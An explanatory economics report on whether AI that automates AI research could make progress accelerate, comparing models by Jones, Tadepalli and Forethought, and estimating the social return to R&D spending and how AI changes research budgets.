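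For the last term they compare systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the computing power used in training. The result, 6.5, means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep growth from slowing, those 4.5 points must double research effort without any help from extra staff or computers. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. (This is a logarithmic figure. With ordinary compounding it is nearer 17%.)

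There was almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds to productivity, so this calculation is rough. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that whole gain came over the 16 points, each point added 9%, a little over half the threshold. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make the engineers about 12 times as productive.

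Even 9% a point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineering raises total research effort by less, since research also needs experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. The calculation is also mismatched, because the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

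The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on how fast efficiency has been growing, and published figures differ widely. Keeping the assumption that research effort triples each year gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for all three rates, but the lowest covers only the main phase of training and the highest covers every kind of software improvement. At the highest rate, a gain of 9% a point would be enough to reach the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. It is reasonable to conclude that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but one better measurement could change that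 conclusion.

### Why the gain per point is probably rising

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the later points added 13% each. The rise is clear over a longer period, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

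AI also seems to be getting better at choosing the next research step, which matters most when few experiments can be run. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Company spending suggests the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows the current share, which could still be small if it started out tiny. Even with the highest estimate of g (0.3), the exponent from the comparison of smarter and more researchers, the loop could not sustain itself until AI labour took up half of all research spending.

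Extra spending on the same system may add little, however. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with people who had contributed improvements suggested that each 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. One agent found its first improvements more cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, apparently because it had used up the easy ideas. This was a single run on one problem, though the result resembles the failure of repeated attempts on most of the Erdős problems.

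Some improvements also soon reach a limit. If a program already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, even the best engineer can only double its speed. AI that excels at such work could speed up progress only until those gains run out. AI could also become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at medicine or management, so faster AI research wouldn't necessarily speed up the rest of the economy.

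The calibration leaves out a second loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. It would be slower, since companies have to build the data centres first.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI is speeding up research enough now. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued while the number of researchers and computers stayed fixed. Their answers can differ without contradicting each other.

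Capability is again the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its output per unit of computing power used to run it, not to train it. Doing a task better also counts as a gain in efficiency, so a system that starts writing cleaner code with the same computing power has become more efficient in his sense, not more capable.

Each has its own return:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

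capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort]

Both must exceed 1. If the efficiency return is too low, doubling research effort less than doubles AI labour, and progress slows. If the capability return is too low, the tasks left to people increasingly hold back the rest. The term (1 − σ) makes the capability condition stricter when tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

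Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent data, then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that he considered plausible:

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and on a model that leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. His firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

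The efficiency return is close to 1 because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. But the 2.5 is a weighted average of estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Using that study alone would give a return of 1.36.

A study of training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 is at the other extreme. It accounts for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, but almost all of this came from changes whose benefit grows with computing power. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over the whole period, with a return of 0.1. Past progress might therefore be a poor guide to what software alone could achieve if computing power stayed fixed.

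Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have developed methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of computing power were fixed, researchers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Nobody has tested how fast that search would progress at the frontier.

The efficiency return also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, and including computing power for experiments would reduce the return to 0.8. He calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs together.

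### From the length of tasks to their share

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the task share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a four-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and usually a larger share of shorter ones. The horizon of the leading systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth a year.

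To convert a horizon into a task share, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Across 96 of METR's test tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, 74% of the working hours were in tasks longer than four hours and 37% in tasks longer than eight. AI with a four-hour horizon would therefore leave people 74% of the work.

He fits a power law to the longer tasks:

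share of work left to people ∝ horizon^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60% of the remaining human work, because 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4. If people do 74% of the work at a four-hour horizon, they would do about 30% at eight hours, 12% at sixteen and 5% at thirty-two.

Part of the growth in horizons came from training on more computers, but the model holds the number of computers fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share by about 69% a year, whereas the capability condition requires only 28%. The return of 3.45 measures this gap.

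The fit uses only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would still be about 1.4, so this change doesn't alter the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the lengths of test tasks reflect what METR chose to test, not how AI researchers spend their time. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike deciding whether a confusing result deserves another month of work. Tadepalli found similar or steeper curves in two other collections of tasks, but one excluded most long tasks by design and the other covers occupations far from AI research. If the hard part of research is judgement, AI may pass the eight-hour tests well before it can take over eight-hour research tasks.

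### Why Jones and Tadepalli find different limits

Jones finds that the share of tasks machines perform determines whether research can speed up tenfold, while Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the tighter limit. Jones assumes a laboratory with a fixed budget that buys machines at a fixed price, so when AI takes over a researcher's tasks, the laboratory can spend the salary on more AI. Tadepalli assumes a fixed stock of computers, so automating another task only spreads the same computing power more thinly.

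In the laboratory from the earlier comparison, AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, can do 90% of the tasks, and raises research effort to 11 times what the staff could do alone. With the computers fixed, letting AI do the last 10% of tasks adds practically nothing, while doubling efficiency raises effort to almost 20 times the staff-only level. If the staff cost as much as the computers and the laboratory can spend their wages on more computing at the same price, full automation would also raise effort to 20 times that level.

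The two economists also measure different things. Jones calculates how much a given amount of automation is worth. Tadepalli asks which trend is too slow to sustain growth, and he estimates that automation is already moving fast. Automation could therefore be very valuable even if something else limits growth.

Tadepalli's assumption seems closer to the truth for a burst of progress over a few months, because companies cannot build data centres that quickly, while Jones's is closer over several years. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which expands AI labour even if each chip does no more work than before. But if every AI company tried to shift spending from salaries to chips at once, chip prices would rise, and Jones's assumption of a fixed price would no longer hold.

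### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what happens once AI does all AI research, with hardware held fixed. In its toy example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

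With full automation, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, which means the return to research must exceed 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for this return is 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware is fixed, since much past progress may have depended on growing computing power.

Only part of that range comes from measurement. Their best evidence was for image recognition, where the estimated return was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). They then raised their guess because such studies miss both improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, each of which they thought might double the return. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews similar estimates and treats accelerating growth as plausible but unproven.

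Software could still improve dramatically even if progress slows. In one of Forethought's examples, the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use newer estimates of the return, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI research. Two of the three uncertainty ranges include values below 1. They calculate that if the return stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

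A return above 1 implies that progress would accelerate, but it gives very little indication of how sharply, because the speed also depends on ω. The averages behind the calculation include an ω of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same return but an ω of 0.5, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years and eight months, and software would have to improve roughly 15-million-fold along the way instead of 360-fold. It might well reach a physical limit first.

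### Experiments and training time

In 2024, Amodei was cautious about AI that builds smarter AI because any system faces limits. In AI research, the main limits are computing power for experiments and the time needed to train a new system, which can be three months or more.

Forethought argues that better software eases two limits on AI research, the time training takes and the computing power available for experiments. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better system. Experiments of a given size would also need less computing power. But this second argument fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best system. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each a hundredth the size of its main training run. If efficiency doubles and the company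 uses the gain to train a system twice as powerful, its experiments must grow too, and it can still run only 100.

It is unknown whether experiments have to grow in this way, and the attempt to estimate σ inside AI companies did not settle the question. Researchers already predict some properties of large systems from tiny ones. For example, OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But these forecasts work best for known methods, and a new method's advantage may appear only at full size.

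At least one of Amodei's colleagues is less cautious. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters were more sceptical about a related question in an August 2025 METR survey, which asked whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave it 8%. Clark's prediction could come true without that tripling if systems could build their successors but experiments and training time limited the pace.

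### What AI companies have observed

Anthropic reports the largest changes. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. These figures measure activity, and the experience of software companies shows that little of an increase in code may reach the finished product.

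AI systems have also carried out some research projects from start to finish. They have found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the six-day trial described earlier.

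The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company divided its work on developing AI models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. The estimate is close to the task share in the models, but Anthropic was assessing itself and published neither the list of categories nor the individual ratings.

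A share of 26% is not yet enough for a large acceleration. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour on those tasks would multiply research effort by at most 1.8, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. AI also helps people with the other 74% of tasks, which may explain part of the difference, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

The same figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return. The human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a pace that would halve it in a year. His method implies a fall of about 92% a year before he removes the effect of growing computing power. With the slower rate, and 46% credited to software as before, his formula gives a capability return just under 1 instead of 3.45. Five months of data from one company is far too little to overturn his estimate, especially since automation may speed up after a slow start,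 but it does mean that the condition on capability may be in doubt as well as the one on efficiency.

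## What an extra research dollar returns as AI improves

In Jones's basic model, progress is proportional to the budget, so the last dollar buys as much progress as the average one. Better AI raises both amounts by the same factor. If machines ten times as good make the example laboratory 1.68 times as fast, an extra dollar also buys 1.68 times as much progress.

Jones suggests giving each unit of progress a monetary value, such as the extra output of a more productive factory or the value of a year of healthy life. Suppose a heart-disease programme costs $10 million a year and adds 100 healthy years of life, which the government values at $150,000 each. It returns $1.50 per dollar, and the better machines would raise that to $2.52. A programme that returned only 40 cents per dollar would rise to 67 cents and still lose money. Better AI therefore makes unprofitable research worth funding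 mainly where it already almost paid for itself.

### Where the figure of five dollars comes from

In his 2026 talk, Jones said that society gets back at least $5 for every dollar it puts into R&D. The estimate comes from Jones and Summers's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). They imagined that the United States stopped all R&D for one year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save a year's R&D spending, about 2.7% of its income. But income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so people would be about 1.8% poorer in every later year than without the pause.

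return per dollar = (growth rate / discount rate) / (R&D as a share of income)

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which people mark down future money. At 5%, losing 1.8% of income forever is as bad as losing 36% of one year's income today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of $13.30 per dollar.

This method counts the cost of failed projects and the benefits to everyone, including people who copy an invention or build on it. Studies of single inventions usually miss the failures. But the method also credits R&D with all economic growth and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately. Jones and Summers changed these assumptions one at a time:

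| Assumption | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas also need new equipment (lower cost estimate) | $5.30 |
| New ideas also need new equipment (higher cost estimate) | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

They conservatively estimated a return of $5 per research dollar and found it hard to get below $4. Accounting for health benefits, mismeasured inflation or gains to other countries could raise the estimate to $10 or $20. But combining two of the pessimistic assumptions, the higher equipment cost and a ten-year delay, lowers it to about $3.35 if companies buy the equipment only when the ideas are ready.

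AI could also raise the return by shortening the delay. In the table's rows on delay, cutting it from 20 years to 10 raises the return from $4.90 to $8.10, even if researchers discover nothing extra. AI may not be able to cut the delay that much, because part of it is the time other people take to notice a discovery and find a use for it.

Equipment costs limit what AI can add. Suppose AI made research 44% more productive, raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. If ideas needed no equipment, the return would also rise by 44%. With the higher equipment cost, it would rise only from $4 to about $4.40, because faster growth requires more machines and buildings. Even with unlimited research productivity, the return on research and equipment together would stay below $5.71, since almost all the money would go to equipment.

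### Newer estimates for public research

Jones and Summers calculated an average for the whole economy, while Fieldhouse and Mertens (2024) studied how US government R&D affected productivity in private companies. They examined spending by five large agencies since the Second World War, including the National Institutes of Health and NASA, according to Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth*. They attribute 20–25% of US productivity growth in that period to non-defence government R&D.

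*The Social Returns to Public R&D* builds on their work and finds that their results broadly agree with earlier estimates for private and total R&D. It then models the increases in research funding that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act. If Congress provided all the money, US productivity would be 0.2–0.4% higher after seven years or more. The extra non-defence research would add over $40 billion to output in the peak year.

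These estimates are based on changes in funding, so they come closer than an average would to the return on an extra dollar. But they describe research that people did without today's AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda*, nobody can yet say what public research produces, for whom and how soon, compared with the alternatives. A government would need those answers to tell whether AI had changed the return.

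### What the next dollar returns

The $5 is an average over everything society already spends, and the next dollar could return much less. This happens if researchers duplicate each other's work (ω below 1) or if each advance makes further growth harder (φ below 1). Jones and Summers derive the relation:

marginal return = average return × ω / [1 + (ω − φ) × g/r]

Here g is the growth rate and r the discount rate. Neither ω nor φ is well known, but past growth rates limit which pairs of values are possible. Steady growth in Z requires research effort to grow (1 − φ)/ω times as fast as Z, so given both growth rates, φ determines ω.

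Jones and Summers assume that research effort has grown by 2% a year, like the US labour force. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated 4.3% a year since the 1930s by dividing spending on R&D and similar work by the pay of highly educated workers. The last two columns repeat the calculation with their figure:

| φ | ω, if effort grew 2% a year | Return on the next dollar | ω, if effort grew 4.3% a year | Return on the next dollar |
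|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.58 | $11.40 | 0.73 | $6.40 |
| 0 | 0.90 | $9.00 | 0.42 | $4.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | $6.10 | 0.21 | $3.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | $3.70 | 0.10 | $1.80 |

All these returns start from the average of $13.30. If they started from the conservative $5 instead, the last column would run from about $2.40 down to $0.70. The next research dollar is probably worth spending, but this evidence doesn't rule out a loss.

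Jones and Summers cite more direct evidence of high returns, from studies of companies that increased their R&D and of extra funding for medical research. They also point out that investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one leading venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores had almost no relation to how well each start-up later did. If funders can't pick the best projects first, the projects they reject may be nearly as good as the ones they choose.

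### The best size of budget

Suppose a company values each unit of progress at a fixed amount, and its progress equals productivity × D^ω, where D is the budget. It should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value:

ω × value × productivity × D^(ω−1) = 1

Solving for D gives the best budget:

D* = (ω × value × productivity)^(1/(1−ω))

For example, suppose ω is 0.5 and research on a budget of D million dollars is worth 4 × √D million dollars. The company should then spend $4 million to produce $8 million of value. If AI doubles research productivity, the research is worth 8 × √D million dollars. The best budget becomes $16 million, which produces $32 million of value, so the budget and the amount of progress both quadruple.

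At the old budget of $4 million, the last dollar would now return $2, so the company raises its budget to $16 million, where the last dollar returns $1 again. A company that always chooses the best budget will therefore see no lasting change in what an extra dollar returns, however good AI becomes, but it will benefit by doing more research.

The size of the change depends heavily on duplication:

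| ω | Best budget multiplied by, if productivity doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |

With no duplication (ω = 1), as in Jones's model, the research budget has no best size. The company should spend everything it can raise if a dollar of research returns more than a dollar, and nothing if it returns less.

The best budget grows less if duplication also applies to the extra work that AI makes possible. At ω = 0.5, doubling the work a dollar buys would then double the best budget instead of quadrupling it.

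The same formula gives a rough check on estimates of the next dollar's return. With φ at 0.5 and a return of $6.10, the formula implies that the United States should spend 27 times as much on R&D as it does now, or more than 70% of its income. With research effort growing at 4.3% and the conservative average return of $5, it should spend only about 22% more. The first answer is absurd because wages would soar and the best uses of the money would run out long before spending reached that level. The formula is therefore much more reliable for the direction of a budget change than for its size.

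### When cheaper research means less spending

Some research has a fixed goal, and AI reduces how much is worth spending on it. A car company that only has to meet a new pollution limit, for example, gains nothing from cutting pollution further. Doubling the productivity of its research halves the cost of meeting the limit if ω is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if ω is 0.5.

Most research falls between having a fixed goal and having a fixed value for every extra unit of progress. A first drug for a disease may be worth billions of dollars, while a fifth that works equally well may be worth very little. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how much more progress people want when it gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of a unit of progress falls by half. If people want 1.4 times as much, spending falls by 30%. If they want twice as much, spending stays the same, and if they want four times as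 much, it doubles.

Computer chips have been close to the last case. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet companies kept hiring them. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand stayed high because chips have so many uses. AI may have a similar effect in fields where advances lead to new products, and the opposite effect where researchers mostly help companies meet fixed standards.

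Public research budgets also depend on politics. Jones thinks societies greatly underinvest in research because voters don't fully appreciate how it benefits them. If politics keeps a budget below its optimal size, AI can't raise it to the level given by the formula, but it can still increase how much research each dollar produces.

### Why the early gains fade

The faster growth that follows an improvement in AI fades if φ is below 1. Dividing the idea production function by Z shows why:

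growth rate of Z = productivity × effort^ω / Z^(1−φ)

Suppose AI doubles research productivity once and research effort keeps growing as before. Z's growth rate doubles at first, but further gains become harder as Z rises. The growth rate returns to its old level only when Z^(1−φ) is twice what it would have been without the doubling. In the long run, Z is therefore higher by a factor of 2^(1/(1−φ)), but its growth rate is unchanged.

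At φ = −1, this factor is the square root of 2, a permanent gain of 41%. If Z is productivity and was growing by 1.8% a year, the change looks like this:

| Years after the doubling | Yearly growth | Productivity compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | The same |
| 10 | 2.8% | 14% higher |
| 20 | 2.4% | 23% higher |
| 50 | 2.0% | 35% higher |
| Long run | 1.8% | 41% higher |

If productivity kept growing at its first-year rate for 50 years, it would be about 2.4 times as high as on the old path, instead of 1.35 times.

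The results of Bloom and colleagues help to put numbers on φ. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for pay. If ω is 1, the yearly fall in this measure divided by the growth rate of Z equals 1 − φ. For the United States, taking productivity growth as 1.8% a year, and for chips, this gives:

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | Growth of Z | Implied φ | Long-run gain from one doubling |
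|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.1% | 1.8% | −1.8 | 28% |
| Chip density | 6.8% | 35% | 0.8 | 35-fold |

The two gains differ greatly in size but are similar when measured in years. An extra 28% would put the US economy about 14 years ahead of its old path, and chips 35 times as dense would be about ten years ahead. Each lead equals the time research productivity took to fall by half, because doubling it once reverses one halving. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year in work on crop yields and on deaths from cancer and heart disease, so doubling it there would also give a lead of about 14 years.

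These leads depend on ω. At ω = 0.5, duplication accounts for part of the fall in research productivity, so φ is higher and the gains last longer. The long-run gain for the US economy would be 53%, a lead of more than 23 years. For chips it would be about 1,250-fold, a lead of 20 years.

If AI's contribution to research rose by 5.1% a year, it would offset the historical decline (with ω at 1), and the United States could keep growing at its old rate without hiring more researchers. The economic benefit would be large, even though growth statistics would show no acceleration.

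Fading also matters less for outcomes that people don't value in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the standard. Chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first. Even if it takes 25 times as many researchers, each of them adds over a million times as much. Research has therefore become far more productive if users benefit equally from every extra transistor, but less productive if they benefit equally from each doubling. For life expectancy, an extra year is probably worth about the same whether people live to 70 or 80, so it makes more sense to ask whether φ is below 0 than whether it is below 1.

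### Rising pay for researchers

Jones's assumption of fixed wages becomes unrealistic if AI raises the demand for researchers across a whole field at once. In the example laboratory, making machines ten times as good raises the share of the budget spent on people from 67% to 86%. Jones said in his talk that money flows to the work that remains hard, so researchers should be well paid as long as people are the bottleneck.

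If a field can't recruit anyone new, higher pay absorbs part of the gain. Suppose every laboratory in the field is like the example one, and the field's total budget and number of researchers stay fixed. Laboratories try to use the money they save on machines to buy more human work, but they can only bid against each other for the same people. Pay and progress both rise by 32%, whereas progress would have risen by 68% if wages had stayed the same.

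Doubling the field's budget would then increase progress by only about 4%, from 1.32 to 1.37 times its original rate, while pay would rise to 2.7 times its original level. At fixed wages, doubling the budget would increase progress by 100%.

Higher pay is a cost to the funder but not necessarily to society, because the researchers receive the money. Society loses only if those researchers would have done something more valuable elsewhere. But the extra pay doesn't help patients waiting for a treatment, so a health charity should still care how much of its spending goes to higher pay.

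The number of researchers is fixed only in the short term. Jones and Summers argue that many talented people never consider research because they are never exposed to it, and that education and immigration could bring more of them in. But training a scientist can easily take ten years, and AI may advance a long way in that time. AI also frees researchers for other work whenever it takes over one of their tasks. A funder who expects AI to cause a shortage of specialists might therefore get more from paying to train more of them, or to automate their work, than from bidding up their salaries.

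### What the company gains and what society gains

A company funds research for its own profit, which usually excludes most of the benefit to others. Competitors copy the invention, customers pay less for it than it is worth to them, and later inventors build on it. Jones and Summers cite a review that puts the private return to R&D at about 20–30% a year. Their own starting estimate implies a return to society of 67% a year.

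The true gap between the social and private returns to research could be smaller. Once Jones and Summers include the cost of new equipment, the return to society falls to 20–27% a year, about the same as the private return. Comparing those two figures isn't fair either, because the first spreads the gains over all the equipment as well as the research. Studies of how one company's research affects other companies are better evidence of a gap, and they generally find large benefits.

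Some of the effects on others are harmful. A company that finds a slightly cheaper way to make a machine may take over the whole market and earn large profits, though society gains only the small saving in cost. Rival companies may also race towards the same discovery. In either case, the private return can exceed the return to society, and AI that makes such races cheaper to enter could increase waste.

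AI can also widen the gap between the two returns. Suppose a company spends $1 million on research that is worth $5 million to society, and keeps $1.3 million of that. AI doubles the value of the research to $10 million. If the company still keeps 26%, it receives $2.6 million and has reason to do more research. But if AI also helps competitors copy the invention twice as fast, the company may keep only 13%, or $1.3 million, as before. It has no reason to expand, even though an extra project would be worth twice as much to society.

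Who benefits depends partly on how companies compete. When they compete closely, Jones expects cheaper production to lower prices for consumers. A company with a drug patent can charge far more than the drug costs to make, so it keeps more of the benefit. Patents therefore give companies a stronger reason to use AI for drug research than for ideas that anyone can copy. Basic science usually has nothing to sell, so it still relies on public money and charity.

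### Is research only a fifth of growth?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI doubt that research will be the main source of AI's economic value. They estimate that R&D has contributed only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988. Much of the rest came from companies buying more and better equipment or learning methods from more productive firms. They therefore expect AI to contribute more by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research. They also think AI will be able to do many of those jobs before it can do most research.

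If R&D causes only a fifth of growth, Jones and Summers's starting estimate of its return falls from $13.30 to about $2.70 per dollar spent, which would still make research a good investment. A small share of growth doesn't imply a low return per dollar, because R&D is also a small share of spending. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on R&D and $5 trillion on equipment, buildings and other capital. R&D therefore makes up about a sixth of this spending and, on Erdil and Barnett's figures, produces a fifth of the growth.

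The 20% may also understate research's contribution. A company that replaces an old machine with a better one counts as investing in equipment, but somebody had to invent the better machine. In the growth theory that Jones and Summers use, buying more of the same equipment eventually stops raising income, so lasting growth needs new ideas. Research shouldn't get credit for all growth, since ideas are useless until people put them into practice, but counting only its direct contribution gives it too little. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute 20–25% of productivity growth to nondefence government research alone, over a longer period. That would be hard to reconcile with 20% for all R&D unless the two estimates measure very different things.

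Growth figures also leave out most of the value of better health. If AI helped researchers cure a common cancer, the benefit to patients could be far larger than the effect on output per worker.

Even if the 20% is right, it measures the past contribution of research, not how much AI will change it. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year, with 0.4 points from research and 1.6 points from everything else. Making research five times as productive would initially add 1.6 points a year, as much as doubling the contribution of everything else. Erdil and Barnett could still be right, because doubling the rest with AI might be easier than speeding up research fivefold, particularly in fields that depend on laboratories.

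## How AI changes which research to fund, and when

Most funders can't increase their budgets just because AI has made research more productive, so they have to divide a fixed sum between people and machines, between fields, and between this year and later years. Better AI changes the best way to divide that sum, but it doesn't always mean spending more on AI.

### How much to spend on machines

By Jones's formula for the machine spending share, machines that do half the tasks should get 1/(1 + √C) of the budget when θ is −1. The share falls as machines become better value and rises when they take over more tasks:

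| Cost advantage of machines (C) | Machines do 50% of tasks | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 16 | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 100 | 9% | 23% | 47% |

A laboratory with a falling share isn't using its machines less. It gets more work from them for less money.

The two effects can also cancel out. If C rises from 4 to 100 while the fraction of tasks done by machines rises from half to five-sixths, machines still account for a third of the budget, even though each dollar buys nine times as much research.

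US universities spend about 4% of their direct R&D budgets on equipment and software, according to survey figures in Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. The share is 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics and materials science. These shares are far below the one-third that Jones often uses, partly because his figure also covers companies, buildings and materials.

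Besiroglu and his co-authors then estimated how much of its budget a laboratory should spend on computing if it uses deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. For 136 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, they compared each model's performance with the computing power used to build it and the skill of its authors, which they inferred from publication records. They estimated that 1% more computing raised the rate of progress by 0.11–0.25%, and 1% more skill raised it by 0.25–0.35%. A laboratory that divided its budget in proportion to these effects would spend 29–44% of it on computing.

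That range is a calculation of what laboratories should spend rather than what they spent. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between computing and scientists, and the study's own test gave values close to 1. At σ = 1, machines' share of the budget stays the same however good they become, whereas the shares in the table fall. The results may differ because the studies compare different things. Two computer vision problems that predate chatbots are weak evidence on whether more computing can make up for too few clinical trials.

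Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that US productivity growth would rise from its long-run average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4% if all US research came to depend on computing as much as computer vision does. Growth would rise because investment can keep adding computers, whereas the number of scientists grows only as fast as the population. But they warn that computing may be less useful in fields that, unlike computer vision, have little data.

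### Moving money to the slow tasks

Laboratories lose much of the benefit of better AI if they keep dividing their budgets as before. In Jones's example laboratory, machines do half the tasks for a third of the budget. Suppose the machines become 100 times as productive. Progress rises by a factor of 1.49 if the laboratory keeps the old division, and by a factor of 2.04 if it moves money from machines to the tasks people do. After the machines improve but before any money moves, an extra dollar for people's tasks adds 100 times as much progress as an extra dollar for machines.

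The extra money should often go to experiments, data collection, trials and checking. In his 2026 talk, Jones expected that AI would supply plenty of ideas and that experiments would become the bottleneck.

Staff may move the other way. Agrawal and colleagues describe how AI could draw materials scientists into designing compounds and leave too few people making them. In their model, output depends on the geometric mean of the staffing at each stage. If 100 scientists divide equally between four stages, the mean is 25. If 40 choose questions, 30 design compounds, 25 analyse results and only 5 make samples, the mean is below 20, so output falls by about a fifth even though the number of scientists is the same. Laboratories that specialise in protein structures seem to have avoided this problem. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that these laboratories hired more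 biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions.

Money can speed up only some slow tasks. Suppose a drug trial needs 1,000 patients, 20 hospitals each recruit two a month, and doctors must follow the last patient for two years. The trial takes 49 months. Paying for 40 hospitals cuts this to about 37 months, and paying for 80 cuts it to about 30, but no budget can bring it below 24 because of the two-year follow-up.

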